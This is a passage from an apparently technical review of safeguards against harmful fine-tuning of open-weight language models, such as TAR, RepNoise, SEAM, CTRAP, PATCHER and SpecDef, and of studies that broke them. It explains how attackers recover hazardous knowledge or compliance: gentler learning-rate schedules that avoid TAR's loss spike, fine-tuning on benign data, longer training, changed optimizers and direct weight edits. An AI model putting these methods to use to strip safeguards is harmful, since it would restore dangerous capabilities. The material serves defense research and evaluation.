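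In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to low-rank fine-tuning and to unfamiliar learning rates varies, but they argue that developers can patch such gaps. For example, an attack that combines harmless and hazardous data raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7% against a version of TAR that had not trained on it. After they added a 64-step simulation of this attack to the training, accuracy under the 500-step test attacks of the same kind fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. TAR can therefore learn from a short simulation to resist a much longer attack of the same kind, but its protection depends heavily on the developer thinking of the attack first, which is the usual weakness of adversarial training.

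Qi and colleagues also found that the first released TAR model retained biology knowledge that the standard test had missed. The usual WMDP procedure checks only which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's next token. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the whole answer, accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45%, without any change to the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to contamination in the text that the model was supposed to keep handling well, which had included a lot of biology. They cleaned the data and released a second version, whose score no longer rose with the chat format.

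The second version often answered simple questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. Qi and colleagues measured this using perplexity, a score based on how unlikely the answers were according to GPT-2, an older language model. Less fluent text gets a higher score. They also tested both versions on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had used.

| Measure | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
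|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of answers to basic biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The model lost almost all of its ability to solve school mathematics problems, often because it wrote nonsense. It also complied with ordinary harmful requests more often, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training. Few developers would release a model with these losses. The damage also makes the robustness results harder to interpret, because an attacker gains little from a model that can't write coherent answers, whether or not its hazardous knowledge is protected.

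### A loss spike at the start of fine-tuning

TAR still stopped some attacks some of the time, and Qi and colleagues looked for the reason. They plotted the loss during two of the original attacks that often failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. When they changed the training schedule to make the first updates much smaller, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio largely recovered in every run. The modified attack used no more training steps than the ones that had failed.

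A model with a single weight w illustrates how a steep loss can stop an attacker who is close to the goal. Let the loss on harmful data be 50w², so the attacker's goal is w = 0, and let the released model have w = 1. The slope is 100w, and each step of gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size that the attacker chooses. Whether the attack works from this starting point depends on that choice. If the step size is 0.03, w goes from 1 to −2, then to 4 and −8, and the loss quadruples every time. If it is 0.005, w halves at each step, and after five steps the loss has fallen from 50 to about 0.05.

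This resembles the exploding gradients of some image defenses. In both settings the gradient exists, but a standard attack handles it badly and an attack that handles it better succeeds. A failed attack on an image classifier leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas a bad step in fine-tuning changes the model itself and can ruin the abilities the attacker wanted to use. The attacker then has to start again from the downloaded copy, but loses only computing time.

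Qi and colleagues observed the exploding gradients, the spike and the recovery under steadier training. They only "suspect" that the large gradients caused oversized updates that broke the model, and they conclude that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" this instability. Their caution is justified. Their steadier attack changed the schedule in two ways at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first few steps. The attacks also used an optimizer that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a huge gradient doesn't necessarily cause a huge step. The spike might damage the model in another way, for instance by leaving the optimizer badly calibrated for later steps.

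Some of Tamirisa and colleagues' own results fit the idea that failed attacks had wrecked the model. Where TAR kept accuracy on hazardous subjects low after an attack, accuracy on harmless subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's general abilities as the attacker's problem. But a low WMDP score after an attack is then weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge was inaccessible, since a broken model would score low on any subject.

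In another experiment, they trained a version of TAR without the initial scrambling. It scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio before any attack and averaged 35.5% after the attacks, which were mostly training on biology text. On average, an attacker would have done better by leaving the model alone. More effort should never make a well-run attack less successful, because the attacker can stop early and keep the best result. By the standards the 2018 study applied to image defenses, the 12-point drop means that many of the attacks were malfunctioning.

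Some evidence also supports TAR. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, so the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about one in 1,100. The same attack on another unlearning method took under 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level where knowledge returns. Lengthening the simulated attacks during defense training kept the loss high for longer and raised it further, so the method is clearly achieving its training objective. TAR also resisted nearly all of the 500-step attacks in the revised tests, which included several attacks with a somewhat gentler start. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so their results refute the original claim of resistance to thousands of steps more directly than the later claim of resistance to hundreds.

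Gradient masking is the best available explanation for at least part of TAR's original robustness. A change that only made training steadier removed the apparent protection without adding training steps, which is hard to explain if the harmful weights were far from the safeguarded ones. The evidence is weaker for RepNoise. Reordering the data and using different training code were enough to break it, but Qi and colleagues did not report a comparable gradient problem, so its original scores may reflect attacks that performed poorly by chance.

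### Can harmless data bring the knowledge back?

Both methods are presented as removing or restricting information, and Qi and colleagues tested that claim separately. They argue that if a model has lost a body of knowledge, training on data that contains none of it should not bring it back. If the knowledge does return, the defense must have only hidden it in the weights. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on how many steps the best attack needs or on the shape of the gradients.

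Qi and colleagues largely restored a RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples. They did this with each of two datasets, one that gave the model a new persona and one of ordinary questions and answers. Neither dataset had any harmful content, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the model those answers. Both datasets come from earlier work, partly by the same researchers, on harmless data that undoes safety training, so the result doesn't mean that any 100 harmless examples would work. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could mitigate attacks of this kind. Given what Qi and colleagues found about seeds and training code, a difference in implementation is a plausible reason for the conflicting results.

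For TAR, they fine-tuned the model on the text that it was supposed to keep handling well. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio largely recovered, whichever training code they used. This result is harder to interpret because some of that text may have been relevant to the test. Tamirisa and colleagues had built it by taking a collection of biology-related text and removing the passages that a language model labeled as cell biology, and such labels are imperfect.

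Tamirisa and colleagues ran a similar experiment with economics, which is clearly unrelated to biology. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while WMDP-Bio accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They present this as evidence that people can adapt a TAR model for harmless purposes without losing the safeguard, and the result supports that claim for gentle training on economics. It is much weaker evidence that the biology knowledge is gone, because the training was far gentler than the attacks, and even a failed attack doesn't rule out that a stronger one would succeed.

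Recovery after training on unrelated data shows that a defense hid knowledge rather than removing it, but a lack of recovery doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The ideal control would be a similar model that had never learned the material. If the same harmless training raised that model's score too, the gain would come from something other than recovered knowledge, such as better skill at multiple-choice tests.

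### What the methods may still achieve

A safeguard that only hides knowledge can still be useful if the knowledge is hard enough to recover. Qi and colleagues say that RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions may improve. They add that preventing ordinary users from accidentally weakening a model's safety training through harmless fine-tuning would be valuable, even if determined attackers could get around the protection. They mainly object to claims that are broader than the tests behind them. They compare the problem to certifying safes, where a TL-15 rating makes a limited claim that a buyer can rely on: the safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

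Tamirisa and colleagues make similarly limited claims in their revised paper, saying that attackers can eventually get around a tamper-resistant safeguard and that it should only supplement other measures. Their results for the refusal version of TAR were also modest from the start. After harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded on 63.9% of requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded more often against TAR (31.4%) than against ordinary refusal training (14.7%).

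The refusal version of TAR provided some protection in a more recent test. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own copy on Llama 3.1 8B and attacked it without fine-tuning, by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, the attack succeeded 85% of the time without TAR and 26% with it. Exploding gradients can't explain this difference, because the attack uses no gradients. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because Kuo and colleagues give both 33% and 77% as the success rate on HarmBench for what appears to be the same attack on TAR. They also report that such safeguards generally make a model worse at following ordinary instructions.

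Inventors of defenses had each chosen their own attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, to compare them consistently. It found that current defenses added during safety training were "largely unsuccessful".

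## Self-destructing models and the test of longer training

RepNoise and TAR are designed to stop an attacker from making progress. A self-destructing model lets harmful fine-tuning work but is meant to lose its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a model that can't answer anything properly. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense only needs to prevent one of the two. Self-destructing models are designed to break in a way that some failed attacks on TAR seem to have caused by accident.

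Peter Henderson and others introduced the idea of self-destructing models in 2023. They looked for weights from which a model could still learn harmless tasks but that were already a local optimum for harmful ones, so that small changes would not help an attacker. Their method trains against simulated attacks to keep the loss on harmful tasks high, as TAR later did, but it isn't designed to ruin the model. Three methods from 2025, SDD, CTRAP and SEAM, are meant to degrade the model's general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

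### Unrelated answers and a planted collapse

*SDD*, the simplest of the three, trains models to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A model asked how to kill someone might explain how to make coffee. An attacker trains the model on the same kind of request paired with a harmful answer. As the harmful answer becomes more likely, the original answer has to become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. If the coffee answer starts at 0.6 and the attack raises the harmful answer to 0.9, the coffee answer can keep at most 0.1. Chen and colleagues expect that making a good answer less likely will make the model worse at giving good answers in general.

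That last step is weak because the arithmetic applies to the probability that the model gives a coffee recipe when asked for something harmful, while general ability depends on the probability that it gives a recipe when asked for one. Training can lower the first probability without changing the second. The arithmetic also applies to an ordinary model that starts out refusing, yet harmful fine-tuning usually leaves such a model's abilities intact.

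Chen and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a much simplified model that selects some features of its input and applies a linear classifier to them. They prove that harmful fine-tuning lowers general accuracy in some cases where the original model has more reliable features, and fewer unreliable ones, than the model the attack moves it toward. They do not prove that a real language model trained with SDD is one of these cases.

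Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, built the collapse in directly. They had attacked models protected by RepNoise and by another unlearning method, and found that both were about as harmful as an undefended model after 400 steps. They blamed the model's general ability to learn, which selective unlearning leaves in place, and designed a trap to destroy that ability. Training minimizes

ordinary loss(θ) + λ × collapse loss(θ − αg)

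where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful data, so θ − αg stands for the weights after one simulated harmful step of size α. The collapse loss is low when the model predicts the word "error" regardless of the conversation. The released model should work normally, but a step in the harmful direction should bring it closer to repeating "error" forever.

Yi and colleagues had a hosted fine-tuning service in mind, where users upload data and the provider runs the training. On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples made 65.5% of answers harmful without the defense and 11.3% with it. The protection was already weakening at that point: the rate had been about 2.5% with up to 300 examples and 7.2% with 400. The results also depended on the size of the simulated step. In one comparison, the best step size gave a harmful rate of 2.2% and four others gave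 between 8.4% and 12.2%. (The paper also reports 4.8% for what appear to be the same settings as the best one, so some of this variation may be noise.)

### Gradients that point in opposite directions

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, proposed, ties harmful progress to general damage through the gradients themselves. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign data. The self-destructive part of the training loss is their cosine similarity:

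cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

Minimizing it pushes the two gradients toward opposite directions, where the cosine is −1. An attacker's step changes the weights by −ηg_h, where η is the learning rate, and for a small step this changes the benign loss by about

−η (g_h · g_b) = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_h, g_b)

If the gradients have lengths 2 and 0.5, η is 0.1 and the cosine is −1, each harmful step raises the benign loss by about 0.1. The benign loss would barely change if the gradients were at right angles.

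The full training loss has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more training steps and damages the model more in the process. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests. SEAM therefore also resists harmful training in the ordinary way.

Minimizing a cosine between gradients requires knowing how the gradients themselves change, which is the job of a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid computing it, because they only need its product with certain vectors v, and two gradients are enough to estimate that:

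Hessian × v ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

for a small ε.

They attacked Llama 2 7B with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates, repeating each attack with 20 random seeds. The table gives the average results, in percent, for three of the learning rates. A classifier scored harmfulness. General ability is the average score on four benchmarks, where guessing gives roughly 25%.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
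|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| Middle | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| Highest | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

SEAM lowered Llama 2's general ability by less than one point before any attack. Mild attacks left the model harmless, and strong ones reduced its answers to strings of punctuation and short words. This protection clearly depended on the cosine term. When Wang and colleagues gave the term a hundredth of its usual weight, a strong attack raised harmfulness to 67.5% and left general ability at 47.3%.

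Results on other models were more mixed. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main tests achieved this, but three attacks elsewhere in the paper did. One brought a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 17.5% harmfulness with 40.4% ability, and another brought an 8-billion-parameter one to 12.6% with 35.5%. The third, a weak attack on Llama 2, used categories of harm that the defense training had left out, and it reached 11.7% with 49.7%. The same attacks made the undefended models considerably more harmful, so SEAM still helped.

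### Beyond the first step

The formula for the benign loss holds only for small steps from the released weights. Both gradients change as the weights change, and SEAM's loss controls their directions only at the weights where the developer computed them. A model with one weight w shows what can happen farther from the released weights. Suppose its harmful loss is 4 − w, its benign loss is w(4 − w), and the developer releases it at w = 0. The attacker lowers the harmful loss by increasing w. With one weight, the cosine is −1 when the two slopes have opposite signs and +1 when they have the same sign.

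| w | Harmful loss | Benign loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | undefined (benign slope is 0) |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The gradients are exactly opposite at the start, and each step of harmful training damages the model until w = 2, halfway through the attack. Further steps repair it, and at w = 4 the model is both harmful and fully capable. An evaluator who stopped at w = 2 would conclude that the model had destroyed itself.

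The cosine also does not depend on the lengths of the gradients. If the benign gradient in the earlier example had a length of 0.005 instead of 0.5, the cosine would still be −1, but a harmful step would raise the benign loss by only 0.001. Ordinary training tends to shrink the benign gradient, because it brings the benign loss close to a minimum.

Wang and colleagues tested whether real models have a far side like the one in the table. They ran slower attacks for up to 50,000 steps, and the longest ones ended with harmfulness at zero and ability at about 25%. They also tried attacks that took the defense into account. In one, the attacker also trained on harmless data to protect the model's abilities. Harmfulness reached at most 9.4%, compared with 65.7% for an undefended model under the same attack. This is considerably better evidence than there is for SDD or CTRAP, though it comes from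 SEAM's inventors. They leave attacks that pursue one specific harmful task while preserving general ability to future work.

They also tried to repair a destroyed model with 50 times the computation of the original attack, and its ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. This result matters less than it seems, because an attacker can go back to the original download, which still works.

In tests by Kuo and colleagues, methods that involve no training also got past SEAM and, less often, TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The harmful knowledge must therefore still be in the weights, and a safeguard that only training can trigger does not protect it from these methods.

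### Defenses that hold the model in place

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) contrast self-destruction with "anchoring", their term for defenses that try to keep harmful training from making progress. RepNoise, TAR, Vaccine, VAA and Booster are all anchoring defenses.

Vaccine trains the model to refuse while an adversary disturbs its activations by a limited amount at every layer. The refusals should then survive the drift in activations that harmful fine-tuning causes. VAA starts with a trial run of harmful fine-tuning to find which safety examples the model forgets. It then trains on the forgotten and remembered examples as two groups, under small disturbances to the weights, and focuses more on whichever group the model handles worse.

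Booster simulates one harmful step of fixed length α and penalizes the resulting drop in the harmful loss H:

drop = H(θ) − H(θ − αg/‖g‖) ≈ α‖g‖

where g is the gradient of H. If g has length 2 and α is 0.1, the drop is about 0.2. The only way to make the drop small for a given α is to make the gradient small, at least to a first approximation, so Booster in effect trains for a weak harmful gradient at the released weights. Among the defenses in this section, it comes closest to gradient masking by design. Like TAR's objective, the penalty rewards a flat spot next to harmful weights as much as real distance from them, and such a spot may protect the model for only a few steps.

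### Seventy-two attacks, run for longer

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025, and grouped their training losses into four templates. One defense combines two templates, so the counts in the table add up to sixteen.

| Template | What training protects against | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Limited changes to activations or weights | 6 | Vaccine, VAA |
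| Information removal | Use of the harmful activations present during defense training | 2 | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A simulated attack, often a short one | 6 | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Harmful progress without general damage | 2 | SEAM, SDD |

The look-ahead template covers both strategies. Its loss is

ordinary loss(θ) + λ × R(weights after a simulated attack)

and the choice of R decides what happens to the attacker. Booster's R penalizes harmful progress, whereas CTRAP's R is low when the model has collapsed.

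Zloczower and colleagues argue that every template describes a limited attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. An attacker who keeps training can leave the region the developer prepared for. None of these losses therefore guarantees protection, but a defense could still happen to work far beyond that region, and testing is needed to find out whether it does.

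The researchers built six defenses on each of four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. The defenses were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method designed to survive small changes to the weights. The researchers then attacked each defended model with low-rank fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs. Each run made three passes through the data and took 3,375 steps. They deliberately used the same plain attack throughout, without tailoring it to any defense, and measured the model at 21 points during each run. An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 on 1,000 requests that were not in the attack's training data, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured capability.

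In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The count of 72 out of 72 is limited evidence, because a model that starts near zero has almost no room to become less harmful, and even a tiny rise counts. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so all six defenses had become practically worthless in that setting.

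The defenses didn't delay the attack much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. The attacker usually only had to train longer than the defenses' inventors had allowed for.

Outcomes still varied a good deal. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defense | Harmfulness | Capability |
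|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP's trap should have ruined Zephyr, but the model lost only about 7 points of capability while becoming very harmful. Qwen3 with VAA, an anchoring defense, came much closer to self-destruction, as its capability fell to about the level of guessing.

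VAA on Zephyr is the real exception, with harmfulness below 0.07 at all three learning rates. But even before any attack, the defended model's capability score was more than a third lower than ordinary Zephyr's (0.425 compared with 0.664). As with TAR, some of the apparent safety may just be the weakness of a damaged model. The result also didn't carry over to the other three models.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only one random seed. That would be a serious problem if the defenses had held, but taking the strongest of several attack runs could only have made the defenses look worse. Other limits matter more. The evaluators trained the defended models themselves and adapted the unlearning method from its original purpose of removing biology knowledge, so weak versions of some defenses could explain part of the result. They also used the same capability questions to choose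 the settings of four defenses. The attacks used only one dataset and one training objective. The six defenses did not include any from the information-removal template, or SEAM, which has the best self-reported results under long training.

These failures look different from gradient masking. If a defense had made the gradients useless, following them for longer should not have helped much. Here an unmodified attack succeeded just by running longer, so its gradients must have been good enough. The closest match among image-classifier defenses is ensemble diversity, one of the thirteen defenses of 2020, whose inventors had stopped their attack after ten steps. Booster may have weakened the gradient at the released weights, but that only briefly delayed a longer attack.

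### Simulating longer attacks during training

If a defense fails because its simulated attacker stops too early, the developer can simulate a longer attack. TAR's 64 steps already took a lot of compute, because TAR computes new attacks for every update to the defense. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, a method that needs less compute because it simulates one long attack and reuses it many times.

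PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the first, it runs 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning on the current model and records the total change in the weights, δ. In the second, it puts the attacked copy aside and trains the original weights θ to minimize

½ × loss on safe answers(θ + δ) + ½ × loss on safe answers(θ)

The model thus learns to answer safely both as released and after the recorded attack. PATCHER reuses the same δ for 1,000 updates before simulating a new attack, and repeats this for 15 rounds. This takes 4,500 simulated attack steps for 15,000 updates, whereas simulating a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million. PATCHER takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long if the two stages run in parallel.

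The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The attack used 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems, and was run with five random seeds. PATCHER's training used harmful examples from BeaverTails, and the table shows how well the protection carried over to attacks that used harmful data from two other collections. It gives attack success rates, in percent, on two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

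| Attacker's harmful data | AdvBench, ordinary safety training | AdvBench, PATCHER | HEx-PHI, ordinary safety training | HEx-PHI, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 57.3 |

The paper's headline 67.5% reduction is the relative drop from 56.0% to 18.2% in its most favorable row. Most of the benefit disappears with data from Toxic-DPO. The benefit also shrinks on larger models. On Llama 3 8B, attacks with BeaverTails data still succeeded on 56.4% of AdvBench requests, down from 90.7%.

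PATCHER did much better than Vaccine, Booster and TAR, all of which did worse than ordinary safety training in the BeaverTails tests. The comparison with TAR is not quite fair, because the evaluators trained TAR on the small model for 250 rounds instead of the usual 750.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. According to the language model that produced these scores, the average success rate over three sets of requests was about 51% for ordinary safety training and 21% for PATCHER. When four other language models scored answers from the same comparison, each showed an advantage for PATCHER of only 3 to 6 percentage points. A human check of 650 answers agreed reasonably well with the original judge, so the large improvement may be real, but its size is uncertain.

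Longer simulated attacks did help, up to a point. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, and then leveled off. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* includes a theoretical result that explains the improvement and also suggests a limit. Let σ be the error in the gradient that PATCHER trains with, as a fraction of the true gradient's length. For a small learning rate η, and an attacker who uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation,

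σ ≤ η × [A × T_test + B × (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

where T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, and A and B depend on how sharply the two losses curve. As long as σ is below 1, a small enough training step still improves the defense. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term. The first term grows with the length of the real attack, whatever the developer does.

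Suppose ηA and ηB are both 0.0001. With 300 simulated steps and a real attack of 2,000, the bound is 0.20 + 0.17, or 0.37. If the attacker trains for 20,000 steps, it rises to 2 + 1.97, or 3.97. Simulating all 20,000 steps would lower it only to 2, and at that level the theory no longer guarantees any improvement. Actual results can be better than the bound, and in the tests PATCHER kept its advantage over the other methods as the attacks grew longer on a fixed set of examples. It weakened when the attacker had more examples to train on.

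Zloczower and colleagues also object to longer training because the developer must choose a training budget before release, while the attacker chooses one afterward. The attacker also chooses the rest of the training setup. Switching to a different optimizer raised the average success rate against PATCHER from about 21% to 44.9%, a different training loss raised it above 40%, and one form of low-rank fine-tuning above 60%. The paper suggests simulating a wider variety of attackers, as Tamirisa and colleagues did to patch TAR.

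## Making harmful training slow by design

Booster, TAR and PATCHER train a model against simulated attacks. Other researchers have used optimization theory to identify conditions that slow gradient descent, and have tried to build those conditions into the released weights. Their stated aim is to impair the attacker's training. Gradient masking also does that, so the question is whether these defenses affect the harmful behavior itself.

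### Curvature and the condition number

The gradient gives the slopes of the loss, and curvature is how quickly those slopes change as the weights change. The Hessian, which SEAM avoids computing, is the table of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. Its largest singular value, σ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its smallest, σ_min, is the curvature in the flattest direction. The condition number κ is the ratio σ_max/σ_min.

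Take a loss with two weights, a and b:

loss = (κa² + b²)/2

The loss is lowest at a = b = 0. Its slopes are κa and b, and its curvatures are κ and 1, so the condition number is κ. With κ = 10,000, the loss is a long, narrow valley, steep in the a direction and almost flat in the b direction. A gradient descent step of size η multiplies a by 1 − ηκ and b by 1 − η. If η is above 2/κ, a grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges, as in the one-weight model of TAR's loss spike. The attacker therefore has to use a small η to keep a from growing. With η = 1/κ, the first step brings a to zero, but each step shrinks b by only 0.01%, so halving b takes about 6,900 steps. If κ were 1, the first step would bring both a and b to zero.

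A standard bound covers the general case. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with some curvature in every direction, and the step size is well chosen, then

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × ‖w_0 − w*‖²

where w_t stands for the weights after t steps and w* for the minimum. The larger κ is, the less progress the bound promises.

The difficulty in the two-weight example comes entirely from how the weights are scaled. If we replace a with A = 100a, the loss becomes (A² + b²)/2, its condition number is 1, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. Every pair (a, b) matches exactly one pair (A, b) that describes the same model, so the new form can represent every model the old one could. Common optimizers make part of this correction automatically by scaling the steps for each weight separately, but they do less well when the steep direction involves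 many weights.

### Immunizing a model against one task

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the bound to define what it means to immunize a model against a harmful task. Their attacker keeps most of the network frozen and trains only a new final layer. If the frozen part is a linear map θ and the loss is the squared error, the Hessian for the final layer is, apart from a constant factor,

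θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

where X holds the attacker's data. K records how the components of the data vary together. An immunized θ makes the condition number for the harmful data much larger than it would be without θ, doesn't raise it for other data, and still performs well on its original task.

Both tasks use the same θ, so it isn't always possible to slow harmful training without also slowing harmless training. If the harmful and harmless data had the same K, their Hessians would be identical, and slowing one task would slow the other equally. Zheng and colleagues show that success depends on the angles between the main directions in which the two sets of data vary. Their training method adds one term that raises the condition number for the harmful task and another that lowers it for the harmless task. They prove that each term works alone, but not that the two work together.

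The experiments used ordinary tasks in place of harmful ones. In a linear model of house data, the "harmful" task was to predict sale prices. Immunization multiplied that task's condition number by 19 and reduced the other task's to about a twentieth of its original value. Effects on deep networks were smaller. With car recognition as the harmful task, the condition number rose by a factor of 2.4 in one image classifier and 7.9 in another. The first classifier's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the second's rose by a percentage point.

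The threat model is too narrow for open weights, because an attacker can also train the part that Zheng and colleagues assume is frozen. In the linear case, the attacker doesn't need to train that part and would do better to discard the immunized features, because the definition requires training on them to be harder than training on the raw data. The method also gave no protection when Nguyen, Le and colleagues adapted it to Llama 2 7B in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). After fine-tuning on three mixtures of harmless and harmful data, 28% to 39% of the model's answers to harmful questions were harmful, compared with 24% to 36% after ordinary safety training.

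### SpecDef: the same answers from steeper weights

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, apply the idea to whole language models. (Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.) They begin with a standard result about how many steps gradient descent needs before the gradient is shorter than some small ε:

steps = (L × D / ε)²

D is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, and L is an upper bound on the curvature, so it is at least σ_max. Rosati and colleagues choose to increase L. Increasing D is difficult because a pretrained model is usually already close to weights that perform a new task well, and earlier attempts to move it farther away have failed. Rosati and colleagues also reject making the gradients noisy, because the 2018 study of image defenses had shown how easily attackers get around that.

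SpecDef does this without changing the model's answers. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef might make it multiply by 20,000 and add a new layer that multiplies the result by 0.0001. The output is the same, but it is now extremely sensitive to the new layer's weight. For an input of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the curvature in that weight is 20,000², or 4 × 10⁸, compared with 1 for the original weight. Gradient descent diverges unless its step size is below 5 × 10⁻⁹. If an attacker keeps the step size that small, the change to a weight of 1 elsewhere in the network with a slope of 1 would be lost to rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

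A real layer is a matrix, and its singular values say how much it stretches inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a constant α and adds a layer that reverses the change. Rosati and colleagues prove that the Hessian's largest singular value is at least

c × (largest singular value of the chosen weight matrix)

where c depends on the data and the rest of the network. If the relevant directions don't line up, c can be zero and the bound is useless, so they usually enlarge 25 singular values in each of five layers. This takes seconds. Even with α at one billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by no more than a point.

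### Relearning with and without SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier methods, using models released by the methods' inventors or other researchers. They fine-tuned each model on WMDP-Bio questions at up to five learning rates, with three random seeds, and tested it on held-out questions. Training stopped when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510 steps. They call the doubling of perplexity "divergence" and count it as a successful defense. The table gives the average number of steps and the final accuracy for seven models. ELM is an unlearning method, and SpecDef here starts from the ELM model.

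| Model | Accuracy at start | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defense | 48.2% | 93 steps, 60.7% | 10 steps, 60.9% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps, 60.7% | 20 steps, 67.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 300 steps, 59.5% | 23 steps, 64.3% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 steps, 46.8% | 33 steps, 65.0% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 steps, 30.7% | 66 steps, 61.8% |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | not tested | 126 steps, 61.8% |
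| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4% | diverged by step 10, 19.5% | diverged by step 10, 19.5% |

Every earlier method failed once the learning rate was high enough. An evaluator who had tried only the lowest rate would have thought that TAR worked almost perfectly. At the other four rates, TAR still slowed the attack, taking three to seven times as many steps as undefended Llama to reach 60%. The model with filtered training data resisted the attack longest at the highest rate, but the comparison is rough because it has a different base model. The 60% target is also well above undefended Llama's starting score of 48.2%, so part of the attack's effect was to teach the models to answer this kind of question.

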